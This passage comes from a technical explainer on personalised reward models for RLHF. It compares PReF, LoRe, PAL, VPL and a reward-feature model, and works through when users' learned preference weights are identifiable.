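The first layer has a strength of 2.73 and the second 0.73. We keep only the first and divide its strength evenly between rows and columns, as PReF does. This gives weights of 1.04 for Ana and Cara and −0.76 for Ben, and difference scores of 1.04, −1.04 and 0.76 for the three comparisons. Ben's reward gap in the empty cell is −0.76 × 0.76 = −0.58, so his predicted chance of picking the first response is 36%. This prediction comes from his disagreement with Ana and Cara on the other two comparisons.

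PReF then trains the network to reproduce the difference scores from the text of the responses, using squared error as the loss. Next, it trains the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood, using the same loss as the reward-feature model. This second step is necessary because the SVD treats each choice as a number to approximate, although a choice is a random draw from a probability. Shenfeld and colleagues apply the SVD to the original table of ones and zeros, which they regard as a noisy version of the table of probabilities.

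They also add a ridge penalty on the users' weights, with a strength of 0.02. Without it, either the weights or the scores tended to become very large, because multiplying one and dividing the other by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The penalty alone doesn't fix the scale, because halving all the weights and doubling all the scores cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the predictions. In principle the network could keep shrinking the weights and increasing the scores forever, but in practice training stops after 500 or 1,000 steps.

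To see which parts mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds for each version of the method. Replacing the SVD with a random start made the results vary much more between seeds, especially for users who were not in the training data. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. The two additions therefore make training more reliable, but they may not be necessary, since Barreto and colleagues got good results from standard gradient descent with no special starting point. A developer who can train several models could also keep whichever one best predicts held-out choices.

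The SVD requires different users to have judged the same pairs. If every pair has only one annotator, no two rows of the table have a filled cell in the same column. Each layer of the SVD then describes a single user, beginning with whoever answered most often, so the method would start with one "criterion" for each of the busiest annotators. PRISM has only one annotator per pair, so Shenfeld and colleagues could not use its original labels. Instead, they had GPT-4o simulate the participants based on their survey answers and generated about 50 judgments for each pair. Their other dataset, Attributes, is also synthetic. It has 84 simulated users, each with two tastes such as "formal" and "concise", who all judged the same 100 pairs.

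Shenfeld and colleagues say the learning problem is ill-posed without overlapping judgments. This is true if the difference vectors are free parameters, but it seems too strong when a network computes them from text, because judgments of different pairs can still help the network learn the same criteria. The third method trains on PRISM's original labels, without overlap.

### Reusing a frozen reward model

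LoRe, short for "low-rank reward modeling", trains much less than the other two. Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model and remove its last layer, which leaves a network that turns any prompt and response into an *embedding* $e(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers. They never change this network. The criteria are a linear function of the embedding,

$$\phi(x,y) = A\,e(x,y),$$

where $A$ is a matrix with one row per criterion. Only $A$ and the users' weights are learned. LoRe's restriction to non-negative weights that sum to one also prevents the weights from growing without limit.

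The loss is the usual one, except that Bose and colleagues average it within each user before summing across users. Someone with 500 labels therefore has no more influence on the criteria than someone with five. This keeps a few busy annotators from dominating, but it also gives a lot of influence to people whose few labels may be mostly noise.

Because the criteria are linear in the embedding and the reward is linear in the criteria, a user's reward is $(A^\top w_u)\cdot e(x,y)$. This is a weighted sum of the 4,096 embedding numbers, where each user's weights on those numbers must be a mixture of a few shared patterns. With five criteria and 643 users, $A$ and the weights $w_u$ have 23,695 parameters in total, while the two alternatives that Bose and colleagues compared with this method each train more than 2.3 million. The embeddings also need to be computed only once.

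LoRe can't learn a criterion that isn't a linear function of the embedding. The original reward model was trained to give one score for everybody, which put little pressure on it to represent properties on which people's tastes cancel out. This could matter for a criterion such as the share of adverbs. Still, LoRe predicted choices better than a single pooled reward on the same embeddings in all of Bose and colleagues' tests, so the embeddings must contain a good deal of information about how people differ. That fits the suspicion that Barreto and colleagues' frozen baseline failed at least partly because it had too many weights per user. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that put a small neural network on top of the embedding or fine-tune the earlier layers, but they used the linear version in their experiments.

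| | Reward-feature model | PReF | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Barreto and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues | Bose and colleagues |
| Source of the criteria | Gemma 1.1 2B with a new final layer | Qwen 2.5 0.5B with a new final layer | Linear map on frozen embeddings |
| Limits on the weights | None | Ridge penalty | Non-negative, sum to one |
| Training | Standard gradient descent | SVD, then penalised maximum likelihood | Standard gradient descent on the map and the weights |
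| Overlapping judgments needed? | No | Yes, for the SVD | No |
| Rank | 32 in the main comparisons | 6 or 8 | Chosen by validation, from 2 to 50 |

If many users have judged the same pairs, the SVD can make training more reliable with little computation. Without that overlap, LoRe is the easiest method to try first, and training a whole network is worth the extra computation mainly if there is reason to think the frozen embeddings miss something important.

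### How many criteria

If the rank is too low, the basis can't represent some of the ways users differ. If it is too high, each new user has more weights to estimate from the same few choices. Barreto and colleagues also warn that a model with enough outputs can turn into a collection of separate reward models. With as many criteria as raters, the network could reserve one output for each rater and give that rater a weight of one on it and zero on the others. This would fit the training data well but be no use for predicting a new user's preferences.

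The usual solution is to try several ranks and keep the one that best predicts held-out choices, as Bose and colleagues do. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the rank on their version of PRISM, with 40 choices from each new user, and found diminishing returns beyond six criteria. In their data, the strengths of the SVD's layers also fall steeply at first and then level off, with the bend at about the same place. If users differ in six ways, the first six layers should stand out, and the rest should mostly reflect noise and have similar strengths. Looking for the bend takes much less computation than training a model at every rank. But locating it requires judgment, and a taste that only a few users share may produce a layer too weak to distinguish from noise.

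GPT-4o made all of those choices, and the 1,500 people it simulated may well differ from one another in fewer ways than real people do. The rank of six is therefore not an estimate of how many ways people differ. It also depends on the 40 choices per user, since fewer choices would probably favour a lower rank.

Barreto and colleagues' results suggest that too many outputs are safer than too few, at least with clean labels. Their raters differed on 13 properties, but the model needed at least 32 outputs to stay accurate as the raters became more diverse. The version with 128 outputs also worked for new users, even though it had more than twice as many outputs as raters and could have used a separate output for each rater. A network may need more outputs than properties because it learns overlapping approximations of the properties, never the exact 13.

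In some datasets one criterion is enough. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, tested on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images. The model matched or beat the best previous reward model even with a single shared taste for everybody. This seems to be because the annotators followed a rubric. They disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person judged. A low best rank can therefore result from shared instructions rather than similar tastes.

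### Ideal points

PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment", replaces the weighted sum with the ideal-point model from marketing research. In the version called PAL-A, a network $f$ places every response in a space, and each user has a point $a_u$ that the same network maps into it. The reward is the negative squared distance,

$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u)\rVert^2 .$$

Chen and colleagues avoid learning a separate point for every user by learning $K$ *prototypes* $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and making each user a mixture of them, $a_u = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,p_k$, with non-negative weights that sum to one. They initialize all the parts randomly, train them together on batches of choices, and use validation to choose the number of prototypes.

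This is less different from a weighted sum than it looks. If $f$ is linear, we can write $x$ for the embedding of a response and $M$ for the matrix that defines the distances. Expanding the square, as for an ideal length, gives

$$r_u = -x^\top M x + 2\sum_k w_{u,k}\; x^\top M p_k + \text{a constant for each user}.$$

The constant cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of $K$ criteria, one for each prototype, plus a term that is the same for every user. When $f$ is a neural network, the user's weights pass through the network, so the reward is no longer linear in the weights and fitting a new user is no longer a convex problem.

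PAL's main limitation is that it can only represent users as mixtures of its prototypes. Suppose the only property is length and the two prototypes represent preferences for 100 and 500 words. A user with weights 0.25 and 0.75 then prefers 400 words, but no mixture can represent a user who wants 800. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to such people and suggest adding prototypes over time. LoRe's weights have the same restriction, so a new user's reward is always a blend of the basis rewards. The reward-feature model and PReF have unrestricted weights, so they can represent users outside the range of the training users, although predictions for those users may be poor.

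A second version, PAL-B, lets the user's target depend on the prompt and scores a response by an inner product instead of its distance from an ideal point. It can then represent a user who wants long answers to questions about history and short ones to questions about the weather. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of the weighted sum, in which each criterion's score is the inner product of a vector computed from the prompt and a vector computed from the response. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A took more engineering to get working.

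For linear $f$, Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of choices needed from each user grows with the number of prototypes, not with the size of the embedding. However, the proof requires the number of users to be at least on the order of the embedding size squared. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that is about a million users, far more than any of the public datasets have.

### A latent code instead of weights

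Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, move further from the weighted sum. Their method, VPL, does not store or fit a weight vector for anybody. One network, the *encoder*, reads several of a user's labelled comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a *latent code* $z$, a list of numbers that stands for the user's tastes. A second network takes a response together with a code drawn from this distribution and outputs a reward. The two train together to maximise

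$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log P(y \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of comparisons that the encoder reads, $q$ is the distribution it outputs, and $y$ is another choice by the same user. The first term is higher when the code helps to predict that choice. The second is a penalty for distributions that stray far from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, and it does a similar job to the ridge penalty.

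The encoder must learn how to infer tastes from choices, which takes more data than fitting weights. VPL needs several labels from each user because many tastes could explain a single choice. With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to show the model every training choice four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the user's other choices as context.

In return, the second network can combine the code and the response in any way, so a taste for humour could affect the score in casual conversation but not in medical advice, without a separate criterion for each case. A new user needs only one pass through the encoder, with no fitting. Because the encoder outputs a distribution, it also measures uncertainty about the user. Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose which questions to ask, and in a simulated control task they reached the same performance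 with half as many questions.

They also ran into a problem that affects every personalised reward model. Choices determine rewards only relative to one another, and the learned rewards had very different scales for different users. This makes it hard to train one language model or robot on all of them, since the users with the largest rewards dominate. They therefore replace the reward of a response with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data. This probability is always between 0 and 1, so users are easier to compare, but it no longer distinguishes a response that is slightly better than all the others from one that is far better.

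VPL does not give each user a list of weights, so nobody can read a user's code and see that they dislike long answers, or change one entry and predict the effect. It may also use additional answers poorly. Bose and colleagues found that the codes barely changed as users supplied more examples, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL stopped improving after about ten answers, while PReF continued to improve. PAL did much worse than both in the latter test. But when Barreto and colleagues compared the reward-feature model with VPL on VPL's own dataset of four simulated users, the two were level, at 61.6% and 61.5%. The people who ran these comparisons had all developed one of the competing methods, so the results are weak evidence about which is best. The weighted sum's more dependable advantage is that fitting a new user is a convex problem with a known solution.

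### Naming the learned criteria

A learned criterion is only a number that the network outputs and the weights multiply. We can find out what it measures by looking at which responses score highest and lowest on it. Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model do this for the Attributes data.

They first computed the *principal components* of the criterion scores, the directions along which the scores vary most across responses. For each component, they gave GPT-4 the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and asked which property best separated the two groups. A second prompt shortened the answer to the form "X vs. Y". The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match two of the seven attributes that the simulated users cared about.

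They named components because the network's separate outputs need not mean anything individually, since many different sets of criteria and weights make the same predictions. The weights can follow the criteria into the new directions. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are the components, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then

$$w_u \cdot \phi = \sum_j (w_u \cdot v_j)(v_j \cdot \phi),$$

so the user's weight on the $j$-th named component is $w_u \cdot v_j$. A developer can show these numbers to the user in place of the original weights, and the predictions stay the same.

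The names may be misleading. Principal components are the directions in which responses differ most, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to users. Two groups of extreme responses can also differ in several ways at once, and the language model has to choose one difference to name. If formal responses tend to be longer too, "formal" may describe only part of what the component measures. Attributes was a favourable case, because Shenfeld and colleagues had generated the responses to contrast on a few simple properties and knew in advance what the labels should look like. A developer working with real users wouldn't know the right labels, but could give each label to a second model, have it score new responses, and check whether its scores agree with the component's.

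Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made criteria for agreed qualities, such as safety and factual accuracy, to the learned criteria. The weights on the hand-made criteria would have a fixed meaning from the start, and the learned criteria would only have to explain what the hand-made ones don't.

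## Why different weight vectors can explain the same choices

Two different weight vectors can give exactly the same probability to every choice, in which case we can't tell them apart however many labels we collect. This differs from the problem with Ana's four choices, which many weight vectors fit only because there were so few.

### What identifiable means

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call a model identifiable if infinite, exhaustive samples from it would be enough to recover its parameters. Here the parameters $\theta$ are the users' weights and, if the model learns them, the criteria. They are *identifiable* if

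$$P_u(A \succ B \mid x;\theta) = P_u(A \succ B \mid x;\theta') \ \text{ for every user and every pair shown} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \theta'.$$

The definition assumes that we know which user made each choice. Without that knowledge, even less is recoverable.

Ana's weights on detail and warmth are a case where everything works. With unlimited answers, we would learn that she picks the first response 75% of the time when the difference vector is (0.5, −0.7), and 69% of the time when it is (0.6, 0.2). The logarithm of the odds is the reward gap, so the gaps are 1.10 and 0.80. This gives two equations,

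$$0.5\,w_1 - 0.7\,w_2 = 1.10, \qquad 0.6\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 = 0.80,$$

whose only solution is (1.5, −0.5).

Ana's inconsistency helps narrow down her weights. If she always picked the response with the higher reward, we could infer from these two pairs only that both gaps are positive. Any positive weight on detail would fit, combined with a weight on warmth anywhere from −3 to 0.71 times as large. Similarly, Knox and colleagues prove that, for choices between sequences of actions, a model based on total reward is not guaranteed to be identifiable if the choices contain no noise.

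They also require only a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, rather than exact recovery. Several of the ambiguities below are harmless by that standard and matter only when somebody wants to interpret the weights or compare them between people.

### Whatever depends only on the prompt

A user's choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses, so adding any function of the prompt, $c_u(x)$, to the user's reward doesn't change the choice. Comparisons therefore can't show whether a user liked both responses or neither. A criterion such as "the question is about medicine" has the same value for both responses because they share a prompt. It is zero in every difference vector, so the data can't determine its weight. The product of that criterion and warmth can differ between responses, so we can still learn that a user wants less warmth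 in medical answers.

If each response has its own free reward, not computed from criteria, the rewards are identifiable up to one added constant, provided that chains of wins link every response to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites this classical result and warns that, for language models, comparisons of reward are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. People almost always compare two responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt have their own unknown constant. The weighted-sum model makes rewards comparable across prompts by assuming that a person's weights are the same for every prompt. It can therefore estimate how much more Ana likes a certain poem than a certain weather report, even though no choice in the data has tested that estimate.

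A developer may need absolute reward levels, for instance to decide that no candidate is good enough to show. This requires asking annotators something other than which response they prefer. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, which represents disagreement about the response. Choice probabilities stay the same if every mean is shifted by the same constant, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same number. To fix the constant and the multiplier, they add two yes-or-no labels on single responses, which record whether a response clears a lower and a higher quality threshold.

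A response might clear a threshold of 1 with probability 0.50 and a threshold of 0 with probability 0.69. On a normal curve, the first probability puts the mean at 1. The second puts 0 half a standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues took the labels from existing reward models and language-model judges and fitted a single reward for all users. With personal rewards, the thresholds would give comparable levels only if all users had the same threshold for "good".

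### Strong feelings and consistent choices

The weighted-sum model has no separate parameter for how noisy a person's choices are. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, include one, the inverse temperature $\eta$:

$$P_u(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(\eta_u\, w_u \cdot d).$$

Only the product $\eta_u w_u$ affects the choices. If Dan's fitted weights are (3.0, −1.0), twice Ana's, he may feel twice as strongly as she does, or feel the same and choose more carefully. Asking the same questions again can't distinguish these explanations, because under either one, Dan would repeat his answer to Ana's first pair 82% of the time and Ana would repeat hers 63% of the time.

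Even when two users' weights point in different directions, we can't separate differences in consistency from differences in taste. Suppose Eva's fitted weights are (3.0, −0.5). She may be as consistent as Ana, care twice as much about detail, and dislike warmth equally. Or she may be twice as consistent, care equally about detail, and dislike warmth half as much. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities. Hess and Train (2017) make this point about choice models in general. They conclude that numerous published papers are wrong to claim that they measured differences in scale, meaning the overall size of people's weights, separately from differences in taste.

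Tastes outside the list of criteria also change the scale of the fitted weights. Suppose a user has a true weight of 1 on detail and also cares about humour, which the list leaves out. Humour adds 2 to the reward gap on half the pairs and subtracts 2 on the other half, regardless of detail. When the first response has one unit more detail, the user picks it with probability 0.95 or 0.27, which averages 0.61. The log-odds of 0.61 are 0.45, so the fitted weight on detail will be about 0.45. Another user with the same true weight on detail and no interest in humour gets a fitted weight of 1. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, warns that omitted variables affect the estimates even if they are unrelated to the included ones, so estimates from different groups are not directly comparable. Allison, in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, earlier raised the same concern about groups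 whose unexplained variation differs.

Kuha and Mills (2020), in *On Group Comparisons With Logistic Regression Models*, argue that worries about this problem are usually misplaced. One of the two worries they discuss arises only if we treat the model of yes-or-no answers as an estimate of a hidden continuous quantity. Personalisation seems to call for the same distinction between predicting answers and measuring something hidden. We want the weights to include Dan's consistency when we predict which response he will pick, but we would need to know his consistency separately to say how strongly he feels.

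Ratios of weights avoid the problem because the scale cancels. Ana's weight on warmth is −1/3 of her weight on detail, and so is Dan's. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) discusses the most common such ratio in economics, the money a traveller would pay to save a minute. Any attribute can replace money. If we use detail, Ana and Dan would each give up a third of a unit of it to avoid one unit of warmth. However, the ratio becomes enormous if a user's weight on detail is close to zero, and if the weight is negative, the user prefers less detail, so giving it up is not a sacrifice.

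Hess also shows that fitting ratios directly gives the same final estimates as fitting ordinary weights and dividing afterwards. The maximum likelihood and standard errors are also identical. But the direct version is no longer concave, and the ratios can grow without bound from a bad starting point, so dividing afterwards is safer. The equivalence holds for plain maximum likelihood but not with a ridge penalty, because penalizing the weights is different from penalizing the ratios.

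### Many bases for the same rewards

Learned criteria add a much larger ambiguity. As in LoRe, let $e$ be the embedding of a response and let each column of a matrix $V$ define one criterion, so that the user's reward is $e^\top V w_u$. Take any invertible matrix $R$, with one row and one column per criterion, and replace $V$ by $VR$ and every $w_u$ by $R^{-1}w_u$. Then

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = V w_u,$$

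so every reward and every prediction stays the same. With six criteria, $R$ has 36 entries, and we can choose them almost freely.

Even a mild change of basis can alter what the weights appear to mean. Keep detail as the first criterion and change only the second:

| Criteria | Ana's weights | Ben's weights | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail; warmth | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.12 |
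| Detail; warmth plus detail | (2.0, −0.5) | (−0.8, 1.0) | −0.80 |
| Detail; warmth minus detail | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.2, 1.0) | 0.40 |

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. All three rows give Ana a gap of 1.10 and Ben a gap of −0.60 on the original pair. But Ben appears to like detail slightly in one row, dislike it in another, and like it more than Ana does in the third, even though the detail score itself doesn't change. A developer who groups users by the similarity of their learned weights could get different groups from each row.

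With one criterion, $R$ is a single number, and the remaining ambiguity is its sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies several experts who share one reward, each with a trust factor that is negative if the expert tends to give the wrong answer. Reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust factors changes no probability. If two experts agree and a third contradicts them, we therefore can't tell from their choices whether the pair or the third expert tends to be wrong. Deciding requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that most experts tend to be right.

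Penalties remove only part of the ambiguity. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise only the weights, but penalising the criteria too would still permit rotations, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. *Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks* (2026), which models links between two kinds of network member, penalises both sets of factors and still leaves the rotation undetermined. It picks one rotation by convention and interprets only the products of the two sets of factors.

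Shenfeld and colleagues named their criteria using principal components, which remove the ambiguity from rotating the criteria but not from stretching them. If the network produces one criterion on a scale ten times larger, and everyone's weight on it is ten times smaller, that criterion will dominate the first component. The names can therefore depend on arbitrary scaling.

### Criteria that always rise together

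Naming the criteria fixes $R$, but their weights can still be unidentifiable. Suppose the criteria are detail and length, and in every pair the responses' difference in detail score equals their difference in length score. Every difference vector then has the form $(t, t)$, and the reward gap is $(w_1 + w_2)\,t$. Weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) give the same predictions, as do any other weights that add up to 2.

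They disagree as soon as a response is detailed and short. Compare such a response with a vague, long one, with a difference vector of (0.5, −0.5):

| Weights (detail, length) | Gap when detail and length both rise by 0.5 | Probability of picking the detailed, short response |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| (5, −3) | 1.0 | 0.98 |

In general, the gaps on the observed pairs determine the weights exactly when the difference vectors *span* the criterion space, meaning that every vector in the space is a linear combination of them. Suppose $w$ and $w'$ give the same gap on every observed pair. Then $(w - w') \cdot d_i = 0$ for all $i$, so $w - w'$ is at right angles to every difference vector. If the difference vectors span the space, only the zero vector satisfies this, so the weights are equal. Otherwise some non-zero vector, here (1,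 −1), is at right angles to all of them, and we can add any multiple of it to the weights without changing a prediction on these pairs. Cherukuri and Lala assume spanning in their recovery theorem.

With 20 criteria, each user needs at least 20 comparisons with linearly independent difference vectors before all of that user's weights are identifiable, however much data other users supply. If the criteria are also learned, the users' weight vectors must span the criterion space too. If every user weighted two criteria in the same ratio, we could infer only the combined score of those two criteria from their choices.

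A ridge penalty hides the problem. Of all the weight pairs that add up to 2, (1, 1) has the smallest norm, so a lightly penalised fit returns an even split. This split comes entirely from the penalty, but it can be mistaken for evidence that the user cares equally about detail and length.

Near-collinearity is more common than exact collinearity. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.98 across the difference vectors, the variance of each estimated weight is about 25 times what it would be with uncorrelated criteria, so the same precision takes about 25 times as many comparisons. The sum of the two weights remains easy to estimate. Eldagla and colleagues found a cosine of 0.98 between the embedding directions for "safety" and "values", two concepts in their library. They measured redundancy by *effective rank*, which is 5 for five equally strong, independent concepts and 1 for five copies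 of one concept. Their five concepts for general quality had an effective rank of 1.54. For their synthetic users, they kept only one of the five and added six concepts about style.

It matters whether the user cares about detail or length because a language model trained on the reward may write responses unlike any in the comparisons, including long ones with little detail. With a weight of 0 on detail and 2 on length, padding raises the reward, and a user who wanted detail gets long, empty answers. The direct remedy is to write pairs that separate detail from length, such as a short, detailed answer against a long, vague one.

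### What each remedy costs

The Bradley–Terry model sets the noise to a standard level, so a user's weights also reflect how consistently they choose. Kim and colleagues instead fix the length of every weight vector. This discards the information about consistency, so their model can rank responses but can't predict how likely the user is to agree with the ranking.

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so it can't represent a user's dislike of a criterion with a negative weight. If the criteria are learned, adding one more is enough in principle to make up for this. For example, a user's signed weights on two criteria are a point on a plane, and a large enough triangle around zero contains every user's point. Each point is then a mixture of the triangle's three corners, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The corners serve as the new criteria, but they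 are blends such as "more detail and less warmth", which are harder to name.

Eldagla and colleagues write that removing this restriction loses identifiability, but keeping it doesn't guarantee identifiability either. Suppose there are two learned criteria and every user's weight on the first is between 0.4 and 0.6. We could replace the first criterion with a 60/40 mixture of the two and the second with a 40/60 mixture. The weights would then run from 0 to 1, and the predictions would be the same. A user whose weight on the original first criterion was 0.6 would have a weight of 1 on the new one. Users' choices determine the weights only if some users each care about a single criterion.

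Anchoring the weights to named criteria, each with a fixed meaning, removes $R$ completely but risks leaving out something that matters. A criterion's meaning also depends on which model is used for scoring. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical prompts to write contrasting texts for six concepts, then computed a direction for each concept from each model's texts. The two models' directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the directions were partly opposed, even though both sets of texts looked correct. Sampling error can't explain this, because directions computed from two halves of one model's texts had an average cosine of about 0.95. A user's weight on "repetition" could therefore change sign when the scoring model changes.

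A change of basis $R$ doesn't affect the product $Vw_u$, which is the user's reward direction in the embedding space, or the rewards and predicted probabilities. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report these directions instead of the separate columns of $V$. The direction for the population as a whole was almost identical across ten random seeds, with a cosine of 0.9999, and the cosine reached 0.86 across different splits of the data. But each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers that people can't interpret. To get readable axes, they suggest taking the directions in which users differ most and rotating them so that each has a few large entries and many small ones. This rotation is a convention, because every other basis fits the data equally well.

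A developer can also report how uncertain the weights remain given the choices. *The Missing Coefficients* does this for named rewards by using a probability distribution over their weights. In simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is the most favourable test, because the simulations drew users from the method's own model and prior. The intervals are for weights multiplied by consistency, because the choices determine only that product.

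### When two users' weights are comparable

Two weight vectors are comparable only if they refer to the same criteria in the same basis. If the criteria are learned, comparing weights from two training runs requires aligning their bases first, even if both runs used the same data.

Each user's difference vectors must also span the criterion space. If detail and length rose together in the pairs Ben judged, the split between his two weights reflects the ridge penalty rather than his taste. Ana's split reflects her taste if she judged pairs in which detail and length varied separately. The penalty also shrinks the weights of a user with ten labels more than those of a user with two hundred, so the user with more labels will seem to have stronger preferences.

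When these conditions hold, we can compare the directions of users' weight vectors and the ratios between each user's weights. To compare the vectors' sizes or a single weight between two users, as in "Eva cares more about detail than Ana", we also have to assume that both users are equally consistent and that criteria missing from the list affect them equally.

For an overall measure of agreement, we can compare two users' reward gaps on a fixed set of pairs. Let $S$ be the average of $dd^\top$ over those pairs. The similarity of users $a$ and $b$ is

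$$\frac{w_a^\top S\, w_b}{\sqrt{(w_a^\top S\, w_a)(w_b^\top S\, w_b)}}.$$

The measure is 1 when the users' gaps are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposed. A change of basis doesn't affect it, because the changes to $S$ and the weights cancel. Each user's scale also cancels. If detail and warmth vary equally and independently across the pairs, the measure is −0.12 for Ana and Ben in every row of the earlier table. It does depend on which pairs are chosen, since two people can agree about recipes and disagree about politics.

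### Many users who share one metric

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much data is needed to recover users' ideal points when users share part of the model and every item has $d$ known features. A matrix $M$, shared by all users, determines how much each feature, and each pair of features, counts towards an item's distance from a user's ideal point. As with PAL, the squared distance expands into a weighted sum. Here the squares and products of features have the same weights for everyone, while each user has $d$ personal weights on the features themselves.

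The shared matrix has $D = d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, so with $K$ users there are $D + dK$ unknowns. Canal and colleagues first assume that each answer reveals the exact difference between two squared distances. Recovering all the unknowns then requires at least $D + dK$ answers in total, at least $d$ from each user, and at least $D + d + 1$ different items. With 10 features, $D$ is 55, so a single user would have to give at least 65 answers, while 55 users would need to give at least 11 each on average. The minimum number of items stays at 66 regardless of the number of users, and with 100 features it would be 5,151.

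Meeting these minimum counts isn't always enough. Canal and colleagues construct a case in which recovery still fails, but they also describe a way of choosing pairs that needs only the minimum. Each user answers $d$ questions that determine their own weights, and the remaining $D$ questions, spread over all users, determine the shared matrix. Those questions must keep introducing new items, so that no answer follows from earlier ones. If the items' features come from a continuous distribution, recovery then succeeds with probability 1.

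Real answers are noisy, and for noisy choices Canal and colleagues prove that the error in the shared matrix and the users' weights has an upper bound that shrinks as the number of choices grows. The theorem assumes a known formula linking distances to choice probabilities, such as the logistic function, which fixes the scale. As the earlier examples suggest, the bound is weak when the items' features and their products are nearly collinear, or when choices are so consistent that their probabilities barely change with the size of a gap.

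The approach was tested on 48 people's choices between 37 colours, described by lightness and two scales of hue. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a shared matrix predicted slightly better than a separate matrix for each person, but with many more pairs the separate matrices did better. So these people probably didn't share exactly one metric, and assuming they did helped only when data were scarce. The theorems also require known features, so they don't settle how to choose $R$ for criteria that a network learns.

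### Letting people say that they can't compare

Another way to recover more information is to allow more kinds of answer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) aim to learn several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving, from one expert. The expert can prefer the first option, prefer the second, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better in some way.

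Let $\delta$ list how much better the first option is on each objective. In the model, the sum of $\delta$ determines how likely the expert is to prefer one option, and the spread of $\delta$ around its average determines how likely the expert is to answer "incomparable". If the first option is better by 2 on both speed and safety, the sum is large and the spread is zero, so the expert will probably choose it. If it is better by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on safety, the sum is zero and the spread is large. With moderate settings for the model's other parameters, the expert then calls the options incomparable about 80% of the time.

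Ordinary choices in this model would reveal only the sum of the objectives. The fourth answer, "incomparable", also reveals the size of the conflict between them. With two objectives, the sum and the size of the difference determine both, except for a *conflict scale* and which one is speed and which is safety. The scale is undetermined because an expert who readily says "incomparable" looks the same as one whose objectives conflict more strongly, much as consistent users look like users with strong preferences.

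For three objectives, the spread measures how far $\delta$ is from an equal gain on all of them, but not in which direction. Gains of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and the same spread, so each of the four answers has the same probability in both cases. Rotating every $\delta$ around the line of equal gains therefore gives infinitely many sets of objectives that fit the same answers.

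The sum of the objectives remains identifiable however many there are, so a system can still find the best behaviour when all objectives count equally. With two objectives, optimising any weighted mixture of the learned ones also gives a behaviour that is *Pareto optimal* for the true ones, meaning that no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. With three, this holds only for mixtures close to equal weights, and the guarantee for other mixtures is approximate. Drago and colleagues describe the guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives and conjecture that this limit is intrinsic to using four kinds of answer. Their results are theoretical, illustrated in a small simulated grid world, so they don't show how reliably people would use the fourth answer.

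Even the two-objective result requires the expert to see at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct difference vectors for $k$ known features, or 55 for 10 features, because the spread depends on products of features as well as on the features themselves. Asking which option is better on each named objective, as Peng and colleagues did with mushrooms, would avoid the rotations, but it requires knowing the objectives in advance.

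## What pooled labels reveal about a group

When labels can't be linked to annotators, as in HH, we know only what share of annotators favoured each response, and very different groups can produce the same share.

### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose half of the labels on a pair favour response A. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that three different kinds of group could have produced this split. Everyone may be torn, preferring A on some days and B on others. Half the group may always pick A while the other half always picks B. Or nobody may have a preference, and people click at random because the form requires a choice.

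A developer would want to average out the noise for the torn group, personalise for the camps, and let the indifferent group abstain. But no amount of anonymous data can show which group produced the labels. If two groups produce the same label shares, any test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

To see which extra data would help, code a choice of A as 1, a choice of B as −1 and "no preference" as 0. Let $m$ be one person's average answer if we could ask them the same question many times. Three numbers then describe the group:

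- $\mu$, the mean of $m$ across people, is the group's overall lean.
- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ across people, is the *persistent disagreement*.
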